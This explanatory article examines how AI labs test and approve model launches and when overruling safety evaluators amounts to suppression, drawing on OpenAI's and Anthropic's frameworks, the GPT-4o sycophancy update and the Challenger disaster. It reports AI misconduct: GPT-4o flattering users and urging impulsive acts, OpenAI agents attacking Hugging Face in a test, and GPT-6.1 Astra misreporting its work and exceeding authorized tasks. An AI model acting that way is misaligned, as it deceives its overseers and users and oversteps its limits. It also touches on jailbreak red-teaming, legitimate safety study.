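# Suppression of internal critics and safety evaluators during AI product launches

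## How an AI product is tested and approved for launch

AI companies employ safety evaluators to test their systems for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before the public can use them. Evaluators sometimes find problems that threaten a launch, and colleagues with no testing duties sometimes object to a launch too. An internal critic is an employee or contractor who objects from inside the company. Suppression means stopping people from making, recording, sharing or acting on a safety finding, or penalising the person who made it. Companies usually dispute accusations of suppression, and these disputes are hard to judge without knowing how a launch ordinarily works. For example, a company's rules may allow its chief executive to release a model against an evaluator's advice.

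Developers write those rules down in safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they will test for, what precautions a dangerous model requires and who decides. The two that matter most here are the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. When OpenAI classified a new model, Astra, that September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

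### Testing the model

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), researchers first train and test a new model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), then employees use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review.

The reviews draw on capability tests, which measure whether a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's evaluators test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The framework has two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

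Most of the tests are automatic. Each has a score, set in advance, at which the model may have reached the level being tested for. Evaluators run the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to bring out the ability. If the automatic tests leave doubt, evaluators can do what OpenAI calls a deep dive, using human experts, laboratory studies or outside testers.

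The effort that goes into a test therefore affects its result. An evaluator who runs out of time usually gets a reassuring result, because the abilities she failed to draw out look like abilities the model lacks. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the resulting risk to be minimal (published policy history, Anthropic, 2026). It also lengthened the interval between rounds of evaluation from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality work.

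Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. A red-teamer may act as a malicious user and look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, or build a situation in which the model might deceive its operators. The finding is typically a list of attacks that worked. Engineers may then retrain the model or add a filter, and a second round of testing may show that the attacks no longer work. It is legitimate to revise the finding in this case because the product has changed.

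Findings can also change without any change to the product. At OpenAI, capability results go into a Capabilities Report, together with any "noteworthy observations" that bear on how to interpret them. Evidence about the precautions goes into a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm and the remaining risk. OpenAI does not specify who writes the observations. It leaves the question of whether a model has reached a capability level to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a test score above the threshold is not decisive. This is reasonable because tests of AI systems are often crude and a high score can be an artefact, but it also gives the evaluator who ran the test no special authority over how the result is interpreted.

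Many of the harms that worry critics fall outside this process. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its general rules on how models should behave and how customers may use them. Staff handle such matters in product-policy review, where they decide, for example, which requests the model should refuse and what protection younger users need. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms, and that may well be true. But an employee who thinks a chatbot encourages emotional dependence has no threshold to cite, and the framework does not require anyone to bring her objection to the company's main safety committee.

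### Recommending and deciding

That committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. It reads the two reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and which remaining risks to accept, rather than the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses whether to reappoint them, picks the chair and provides the resources for the safety work. The board of directors oversees Leadership,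 and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but an evaluator who wants it to do so must first bring the matter to its attention.

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. Other staff criticise the draft, and the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, a power closer to a safety veto than any held by OpenAI's advisory group. Anthropic's governance rules do not cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer is also a company insider, Jared Kaplan,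 a co-founder and the chief science officer, who took over the post in 2024.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees set up to have no financial interest in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, both must approve the report if a major part of the case for a risky release is that rivals' models already expose the world to much the same danger. Competition makes this argument especially tempting. The approval requirement gives the board and the Trust a veto that the experts who drafted the report do not have.

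These two companies are more explicit than most. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The study graded only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study.

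A company may have legitimate reasons for giving its safety experts so little formal power. Evaluators study one class of danger, while executives have to weigh that danger against the product's benefits and answer for the result. A committee with an absolute veto could block a useful system on thin evidence, and nobody outside the committee could correct the mistake. The objection is that executives also have the most to gain from the launch, and an advisory system relies on them to take unwelcome advice. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

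Decision-makers sometimes delay a model over safety concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, so it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff whose training runs were awaiting new safeguards would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until that work was done, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November OpenAI was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These delays set back OpenAI's own work, which is evidence against the view that its safety review is a mere formality. But in each case the leadership announced or defended the delay. Nothing in the public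 accounts shows what happens when evaluators want a pause and the leadership does not.

The Astra case also shows why it matters who writes the standard. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* contained both the classification and the safeguards the company would require. Those safeguards may be excellent, but the company that wanted to release the model also set the condition for releasing it.

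Companies can rewrite the rest of the framework as well. OpenAI once said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, but it dropped that limit in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The newer version allows it to release a model rated High once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The Safety Advisory Group advises on such revisions, and the leadership again decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 rewrite, it turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the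 pace.

The law has begun to give these documents some force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). An internal critic who accuses her employer of breaking its own framework can now cite a law. That law will be hard to use when a clause in the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, because the executive complies with the clause by making the decision.

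### The system card and the product in use

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a public account of how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, but it may summarise or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. Because the company writes the card, an evaluator who disagrees with its wording can usually object only internally. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom could notice if the public version were misleading. Outsiders have far less information, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists testing before release among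 the areas in which the public lacks it.

After launch, staff watch for misuse, block accounts and repair safeguards that users have learned to bypass. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious failure, so they call for systems that collect reports of harm in use.

Meanwhile, the company may add memory, a voice or access to other software to the product, or replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. A launch therefore involves a series of decisions. OpenAI applies its framework to significant new features that make the earlier reports out of date, and to small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Someone has to judge whether an update is small, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases, but it may never see an update that nobody considers doubtful.

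An internal critic may well be objecting to a system that millions of people already use. This weakens her position in one respect, because a product needs approval to launch but then stays available until somebody withdraws it. She has to persuade a manager to take away something that customers have and competitors offer.

### What evaluators depend on

Evaluators also depend on the product's developer for the means to do their work. Only the developer can supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests and decide how many weeks testing will last, and companies have at times cut that period sharply. Computing power that a company uses for safety is also unavailable for training or for customers. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes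 with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The reporting lines are also internal. In August 2026 OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. It told The Next Web that its research leads for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Outside evaluators are not part of this chain of command, but they still need the developer's permission to access the model. In November OpenAI began letting a few of them work on its premises, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

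In every American state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so a company may dismiss an evaluator at any time without giving a reason, as long as its real reason is not one the law forbids. To challenge her dismissal, she has to identify a law that protected her and show that she was dismissed because of her criticism. Showing that the company treated her unfairly is not enough. Contractors, who do much of the red-teaming, are even more exposed because a company can let their contracts expire.

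Employees also sign agreements not to disclose the company's confidential information, which normally includes unpublished test results. The law makes exceptions for some reports to the authorities, but an evaluator whose objections are overruled inside the company cannot safely assume that she may make them public.

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or in rights to acquire shares. These awards usually vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and an employee who resigns or loses her job normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested. If the shares do not trade on a stock exchange, she may be able to sell even the vested ones only when the company permits it. An evaluator with such an award has a financial stake in the success of the products she tests, and a larger one in staying employed. She may still report her findings candidly, and people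 with a great deal to lose do sometimes object. But she stands to lose more by objecting than someone paid only a salary would, and her employer controls most of that loss.

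## When overruling a critic becomes suppression

An override is a decision to proceed against a safety finding, made by someone entitled to make it. If "suppression" is to be a useful accusation, it can't cover an override alone, even a bad one. Suppression includes stopping people from acting on a safety finding, and a chief executive who launches a model against an evaluator's advice does stop her from acting on hers. But the company has given him the job of deciding what to do about it. The accusation should apply to people who keep the finding from him, and to anyone, including him, who punishes the evaluator for reporting it.

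### Six responses to an unwelcome finding

Suppose an evaluator is testing a chatbot two weeks before its launch, and she suspects that it encourages delusional users to stop taking their medication. Her company could respond in at least six ways.

A company could bypass the review in which a critic would have investigated a problem, releasing a system without an assessment that its own rules, a contract or the law requires. This is usually bad management, but there are exceptions. An engineer who discovers that a chatbot is leaking private conversations should repair it immediately and submit the repair for review afterward, and sensible rules will allow for that. A company may also abolish a review it considers excessive, but it should follow the rule until then.

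If the review goes ahead and confirms her suspicion, the chief executive may override the finding. He may be badly wrong to do so, but weighing her evidence against the product's benefits is an ordinary part of his job.

To dilute a finding is to weaken its substance, its severity or the author's stated confidence before it reaches the executive. For example, an evaluator writes that the chatbot endorsed stopping medication in a third of her test conversations, and a manager changes this to "occasional lapses in health guidance". Editing is legitimate when it corrects a mistake, and companies have good reasons to cut dangerous details from anything they publish. The evaluator should see the edited text and be able to attach her disagreement, which a manager who believes in his edits has little reason to refuse.

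Sidelining means removing the author from the work or meetings where her finding matters, while she keeps her job and pay. It is the hardest of the six to judge from outside, because managers often reassign people, usually for routine reasons. A transfer can be consistent with good management if the manager would have made it anyway, but it is suppression if he makes it to stop her from pursuing or explaining the finding. Suspicious timing is only weak evidence of that motive, since teams often change around a launch.

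A company silences a critic when it stops her from telling people who ought to hear her concerns. It may properly forbid her to post a working jailbreak online, but not to tell its safety committee, its board, or an authority to which the law allows her to report. Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company, can silence her even after she has left.

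Retaliation means harming a critic's job, pay or prospects because she raised a concern. It is never compatible with good management. Managers can still dismiss a critic for other reasons, so disputes over dismissals, including those at OpenAI, tend to be about the employer's real motive.

A company can do several of these things in turn, and a legitimate first step does not justify the later ones. For example, an executive's right to launch the chatbot does not include a right to fire the person who advised against it.

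### Four questions to ask about a launch

Outsiders seldom know which of these things happened. Four questions help to sort a disputed case:

1. Did the finding reach the decider intact?
2. Did the decider record a reason for proceeding?
3. Could the critic appeal to someone without a stake in the launch?
4. Did the critic suffer for raising the concern?

It matters whether the finding arrived intact because nobody can accept a risk without knowing what it is. If a manager has softened the report, the executive has accepted some smaller risk, and nobody with the authority to accept the real one has done so. Executives cannot read every transcript, so a one-page summary counts as intact if it preserves how bad the evaluator thinks the problem is, how sure she is and what she wants done about it. If the company skipped the review, the answer to whether the finding arrived intact is no, because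 there was no finding to deliver.

A warning can also get lost without anyone blocking it. When Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India in 2022, someone posted on a company forum that the chatbot had called a user "irrelevant and doomed", Semafor reported. The customer service representative on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing, Microsoft's search engine. That looks more like disorganisation than suppression. If a warning was not delivered, one still has to ask whether somebody prevented it.

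Executives who must record their reasons for overruling a critic have to answer the critic's finding instead of relying on their rank. The record also preserves their reasoning at the time, which matters because after an accident they have a strong incentive to remember weighing the danger carefully. Written reasons also prove that the leadership knew of the danger, so lawyers may object to them. But a company that leaves its reasons unwritten so that it can plead ignorance later probably doubts that they are good. The record can be two sentences long, and it is most useful if one of them states what evidence would change the decision.

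Appeals matter because the person who decides on a launch often has a financial or reputational stake in it. That person may still judge fairly, and the prospect of an appeal is a further reason to do so. Few people are completely disinterested in companies that pay their staff in shares, but a director who has no shares and no part in the product is a better judge than the product chief's deputy. Whoever hears the appeal must also be able to delay or reverse the decision.

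Whether the critic suffered for raising the concern matters even if the company acted on it. A company might delay a launch on her evidence and then pass her over for promotion because the delay was expensive. Colleagues who see this may keep their own findings to themselves. This chilling effect is the main reason to treat a penalty as suppression even when the launch decision was sound. The penalty must be for raising the concern, though, since some critics are bad at their jobs and can fairly receive a poor appraisal after objecting to a launch.

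Some of the four answers matter more than others. Keeping the finding from the decider is suppression, and so is penalising the critic for reporting it, even if everything else went well. A missing reason or appeal is usually just poor management. A company of twenty people, for example, may have nobody suitable to hear an appeal, and that is not suppression. But these gaps make suppression easier to commit and harder to detect. Where the rules do provide an appeal, a manager who blocks it has suppressed the finding, because he has kept it from someone with the power to act.

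### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published a frank account of one override. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

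Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests and in a small A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to spend time talking to the model, a procedure it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the update. On 28 April it began to withdraw the update, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call".

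By OpenAI's account, the testers' doubts reached the people who decided. They went ahead because the users who tried the model had liked it, although OpenAI gave that reason publicly only afterwards and did not say whether anyone had written it down at the time. OpenAI mentioned no route of appeal and no penalty for the testers, whose judgment it now says it should have valued more. So this was a mistaken override, but nothing in OpenAI's account amounts to suppression.

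Outside commentators have disagreed about how bad the mistake was. Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, was more sympathetic to the decision-makers, who had something like hundreds of signals, most of them favourable. Odd models are also common in AI development, and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one.

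The sympathetic reading seems right about the final decision, since a company that stopped whenever a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. But the testers' unease was vague partly because OpenAI had built no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of the launch process. So a tester who was right about the model could have only a feeling to set against the favourable numbers. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

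However, OpenAI wrote this account itself, and it neither named the testers nor quoted their reports. Poor judgment is also easier to admit than concealment. The case would look more like suppression if a tester said that a manager had removed a sharper warning from her notes, but none of these commentators alleges that.

### The Bing test in India

In the Bing case, Microsoft allegedly released a model without a required review. Microsoft and OpenAI run a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021, that reviews highly capable models before they are first released or deployed in further products. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft's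 spokesman, Frank Shaw, told *The New York Times* that the company had not used GPT-4 in its Indian tests, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam.

So the test itself is no longer in dispute. The claim that Microsoft ran it without the joint board's clearance is an allegation, though more than one journalist has made it. Madhyamam takes it from an investigation by *The New Yorker*, and it also appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, which draws on insiders. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed which model it used, but this doesn't establish whether it had clearance.

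The two accounts are hard to reconcile on who knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it, but that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell the board about the test, which implies that he knew at some point. One director, Tasha McCauley, reportedly learned of it in an informal conversation after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

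If the reports are right, Microsoft bypassed the review. Even if it heard OpenAI's advice and rejected it, this would not be a legitimate override, because the two companies had agreed that the joint board would examine such models first. The board made no finding to deliver, and the accounts give no reason for going ahead without one. This would be suppression even though the accounts name no employee whom either company punished. More innocently, somebody at Microsoft may have thought that a limited trial was not a deployment and so needed no review. That would explain the missing clearance, but it fits poorly with the report that OpenAI had advised against the test.

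Hagey's account contains a second allegation about the same safety board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, the directors were relying on an overly favourable account of the review, which has the same effect as dilution whatever Altman believed when he spoke.

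### Why being right does not settle the matter

Microsoft next launched its chatbot, Bing Chat, in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft beforehand that the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The warning was correct, and the chatbot went on to tell the site's journalists that it wanted to be human. On this account, though, Microsoft overrode the warning but did not suppress it, since it had heard the warning and Bing was its own product. By contrast, if Microsoft did skip the review for the Indian test, that test would have been improper even if every conversation had gone perfectly.

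Schizer, an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made a similar point. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, regardless of how the model turned out. Musk's side still had to prove those assumptions. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not establish whether anyone had skipped the review.

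Two imaginary cases separate the correctness of a warning from its treatment more cleanly than the real ones do.

In one case, an evaluator reports that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. She is wrong because her scoring program counted textbook biology as dangerous assistance, an error two colleagues find after a two-week delay. The company rightly launches the model, and no harm results. Her manager then gives her a poor rating for being "obstructive" and takes her off the next evaluation.

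The company was right about the model, but it still retaliated against her. Her colleagues will learn that raising concerns is risky, and one of them may have the next finding, which could be true. A company may hold an evaluator to account for careless work. To distinguish that from retaliation, one can ask how the manager would have responded if her faulty program had made a dangerous model look safe. If she would have got only a friendly word and a bug report, then she was penalized for the delay rather than the carelessness.

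In the other case, an evaluator warns that a voice feature will make lonely users dependent on a chatbot. The executive reads her whole report and writes that her study followed only forty people, that the feature greatly helps blind users, and that he will withdraw it if complaints of dependence pass a stated level. She appeals to a committee of outside directors with no shares in the company, who hear her and side with him. She keeps her post and is leading a larger team within the year, but lonely users later become dependent on the chatbot, as she predicted.

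She was right and the company was wrong, perhaps even negligent if forty people were enough to justify more caution. But nobody suppressed her finding. The distinction matters because the two companies need different fixes. The company with the voice feature should ask what evidence it requires before it delays a product. Better protection for critics would have changed nothing there, because its critic already had all the protection she needed.

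Whether the critic was right is also a poor test of suppression, because people usually find out long after the event, if at all, and suppression makes it less likely that they will. A company that stops an evaluator from finishing her tests may prevent anyone from ever showing she was right. If critics counted as suppressed only after their warnings were proven, the companies that suppressed critics most thoroughly would be the least likely to be found at fault.

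### Sore losers and polite hearings

A manager might object that this turns every lost argument into a grievance. Evaluators lose arguments every week, and if they can demand a written reason and an appeal each time, then call their next disappointing appraisal a penalty, launches will stall and managers will be afraid to do their jobs.

Under the four questions, an overruled critic is entitled only to a hearing and to protection from reprisal, which is much less than this objection suggests. The GPT-4o testers lost their argument, and on the known facts they have no valid complaint of suppression. The objection does have some force against appeals, because a determined critic could use them to wear a company down. A company could reasonably allow one appeal, with a short deadline, and only for findings about serious harm. Raising a concern should not make anyone immune from criticism either.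 A critic who says her appraisal was a punishment needs some evidence beyond the fact that it came after she raised her concern.

The opposite objection is more troubling. A company could satisfy all four questions even if it had decided to launch months before and no finding would have changed the date. The executive could read the report, write his two sentences and thank the evaluator. The directors could hear her appeal and uphold his decision, and she could keep her job.

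In a single case there may be no way to tell such a hearing from a real one. The four questions can detect interference with a finding, but not a closed mind. Some outside evidence helps. If the decider said in advance which results would stop the launch, observers can compare his later decision with what he said. If he wrote that he would withdraw the product at a certain level of complaints, they can check whether he does. It also matters whether findings ever change decisions, particularly when the change is expensive.

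Safety concerns prevailed at OpenAI in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

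The findings plainly reached the people deciding, and OpenAI gave its reasons in public. No evaluator was overruled, so there was nothing to appeal, and none of the reports mentions a penalty for anyone. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that, according to Jain, the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. OpenAI gave up that improvement on the eve of its annual developer conference, so it is hard to believe that the decision to launch had been fixed all along.

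It is less clear how far this case counts against the broader suspicion that decisions are fixed. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been commercially reckless as well as dangerous. Safety and self-interest both favoured shelving it. The Free Press Journal also described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such cases could be rare because few models deserve to be shelved or because few findings lead companies to shelve them. Outsiders could begin to tell which if companies published how often they override their evaluators and how often the evaluators later prove to have been right.

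## How critics come to be seen as obstacles

Companies hire safety evaluators to find problems, but sometimes come to see an evaluator as an obstacle when she finds one. Usually nobody decides this. Her managers change how they describe her over a few weeks or months, and each change can look sensible. By the end, they may have stopped listening to her, though they sincerely believe they have given her concerns most of their attention.

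### From colleague to obstacle

Suppose again that an evaluator suspects a chatbot of encouraging delusional users to stop taking their medication. She first mentions it before the company has set a launch date, and her colleagues treat it as useful information about the product. Then the company sets a date, books a stage and tells its customers. The same finding now also threatens the schedule.

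The burden of proof then shifts from the product team to the evaluator. In an ordinary safety review, the product team has to show that the chatbot is safe enough to release. Once everyone expects the launch to go ahead, the evaluator has to show that the chatbot is dangerous, and uncertainty that would have blocked the release no longer does. A manager can make this change without announcing it, just by asking the evaluator what she has that would justify moving the date, which sounds like a fair question.

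When the evaluator has to prove danger, rather than the product team having to prove safety, colleagues treat uncertainty differently. Suppose she has found eight bad conversations in sixty and cannot tell how often real users would have one. That uncertainty used to be a reason for further testing, but now it counts as a failure to make her case. Colleagues begin to say that there is "no evidence" of a problem when they mean that nobody has looked hard enough to know. She may have so little data because the launch date was early, but the managers who set the date still hold the gap against her.

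So she raises the concern again. Her managers think they have already dealt with it, so they look for a reason she persists, and the easiest one to find is her character. They may decide that she is anxious, rigid, or more loyal to some outside cause than to the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company questioned his loyalty after he wrote a memo criticising its security, though OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Such explanations do lasting damage because they let people discount the critic's next finding before reading it.

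Finally, the critic's colleagues stop consulting her. This can happen without malice, since engineers on a deadline avoid meetings that tend to create more work. But if they don't show her the product until the week before launch, she can't object any sooner, and she then looks even more like someone who enjoys holding things up.

A company can take some of these steps without the others, and the early ones are often proper, because products need launch dates and critics eventually have to produce evidence. But by the time somebody buries a critic's finding or penalises her for it, the people involved may no longer think they are suppressing anything of value.

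### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of how this happens concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

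NASA's managers attacked the recommendation in a telephone conference. The engineers had little data, and some of it weakened their case, because gas had also leaked past the seals on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that the engineers had been made to prove the flight was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it was safe.

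In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the decisive errors came before the decision to launch and involved engineers as well as managers. She set out to refute the view that managers under pressure knowingly gambled with seven lives. The commission and the press had settled on something like that view, according to Psych Safety's summary of the book, which has the same title.

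Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept departures from their own standards as normal. The shuttle's seals were not supposed to suffer any damage. When they did, engineers and managers studied the damage, tried to repair the joint and decided that it was safe to fly again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made slightly worse damage look tolerable. Vaughan says that nobody was playing "Russian roulette" and describes the process as "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

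This history helps explain why the burden of proof had moved. By 1986 the official engineering position was that the joint was fit to fly, and NASA's reviewers habitually challenged anyone who wanted to change an official position without supporting numbers. This had protected safety when contractors wanted to introduce a doubtful new part. But on the eve of the launch, the people who wanted a change were the ones asking for caution, so the managers could apply their usual standard of rigour and believe they were being responsible.

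The officials with final authority over the Challenger launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because managers below them regarded the matter as settled. Vaughan attributes this to the way large hierarchies filter information as it rises, even when nobody means to hide it, though the result looks like suppression. AI companies have the same problem whenever a manager summarizes an evaluator's report and the summary is then cut to one line of a launch presentation.

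Before Vaughan's book appeared, most social scientists explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of a close group to value harmony over accuracy. Astronomy notes that the engineers who gave the warning came from an outside firm and could be stereotyped as outsiders, which resembles the step where managers explain an objection by the person who makes it. If groupthink was to blame, the remedy is to encourage dissent in the final meeting, but on Vaughan's account that is too late, and somebody should have compared the damage with the original standard years before.

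Vaughan seems to have the better explanation of why the managers thought the joint was safe, but it does not fully excuse them, because a manager who tells an engineer to think like a manager already knows the engineering answer.

### Why the critic looks alone

Other people usually share a critic's worry, and if they said so, it would be harder to blame the worry on her temperament. *Organizational Silence* (2000), by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, gives an influential explanation of why they don't. In their account, managers tend to dislike negative feedback and may hold unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, provide few ways to send bad news upward and react badly when it arrives. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or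 a waste of time.

The managers then hear very little dissent and assume that most people agree with them. An employee who does object looks eccentric, even if half her team privately agrees with her. Morrison and Milliken's paper is theoretical and does not measure how common such silence is. But it adds to the idea of a chilling effect, because on their account a company can silence its staff without punishing anyone, as long as employees notice that objections change nothing.

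### What AI ethics staff have told researchers

Three interview studies show how far people inside technology companies agree that critics come to be seen as obstacles. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd drew on their own fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large companies with a presence in California, or who had made it a personal mission. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom focused on ethics, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and industry events.

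The strongest evidence concerns launch dates. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time available and resisted recommendations that might delay a launch. One former employee of a large company recalled teams telling her they had no time because they had "to get to launch". Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. One ethics worker thought earlier involvement would have prevented most of the resulting anger.

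One interviewee, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether the company should slow some features down to prevent harm, and the burden of proof fell on the team. To persuade anyone, he said, it had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete, partly because the company's data systems were poorly suited to collecting it, so the company carried on by default.

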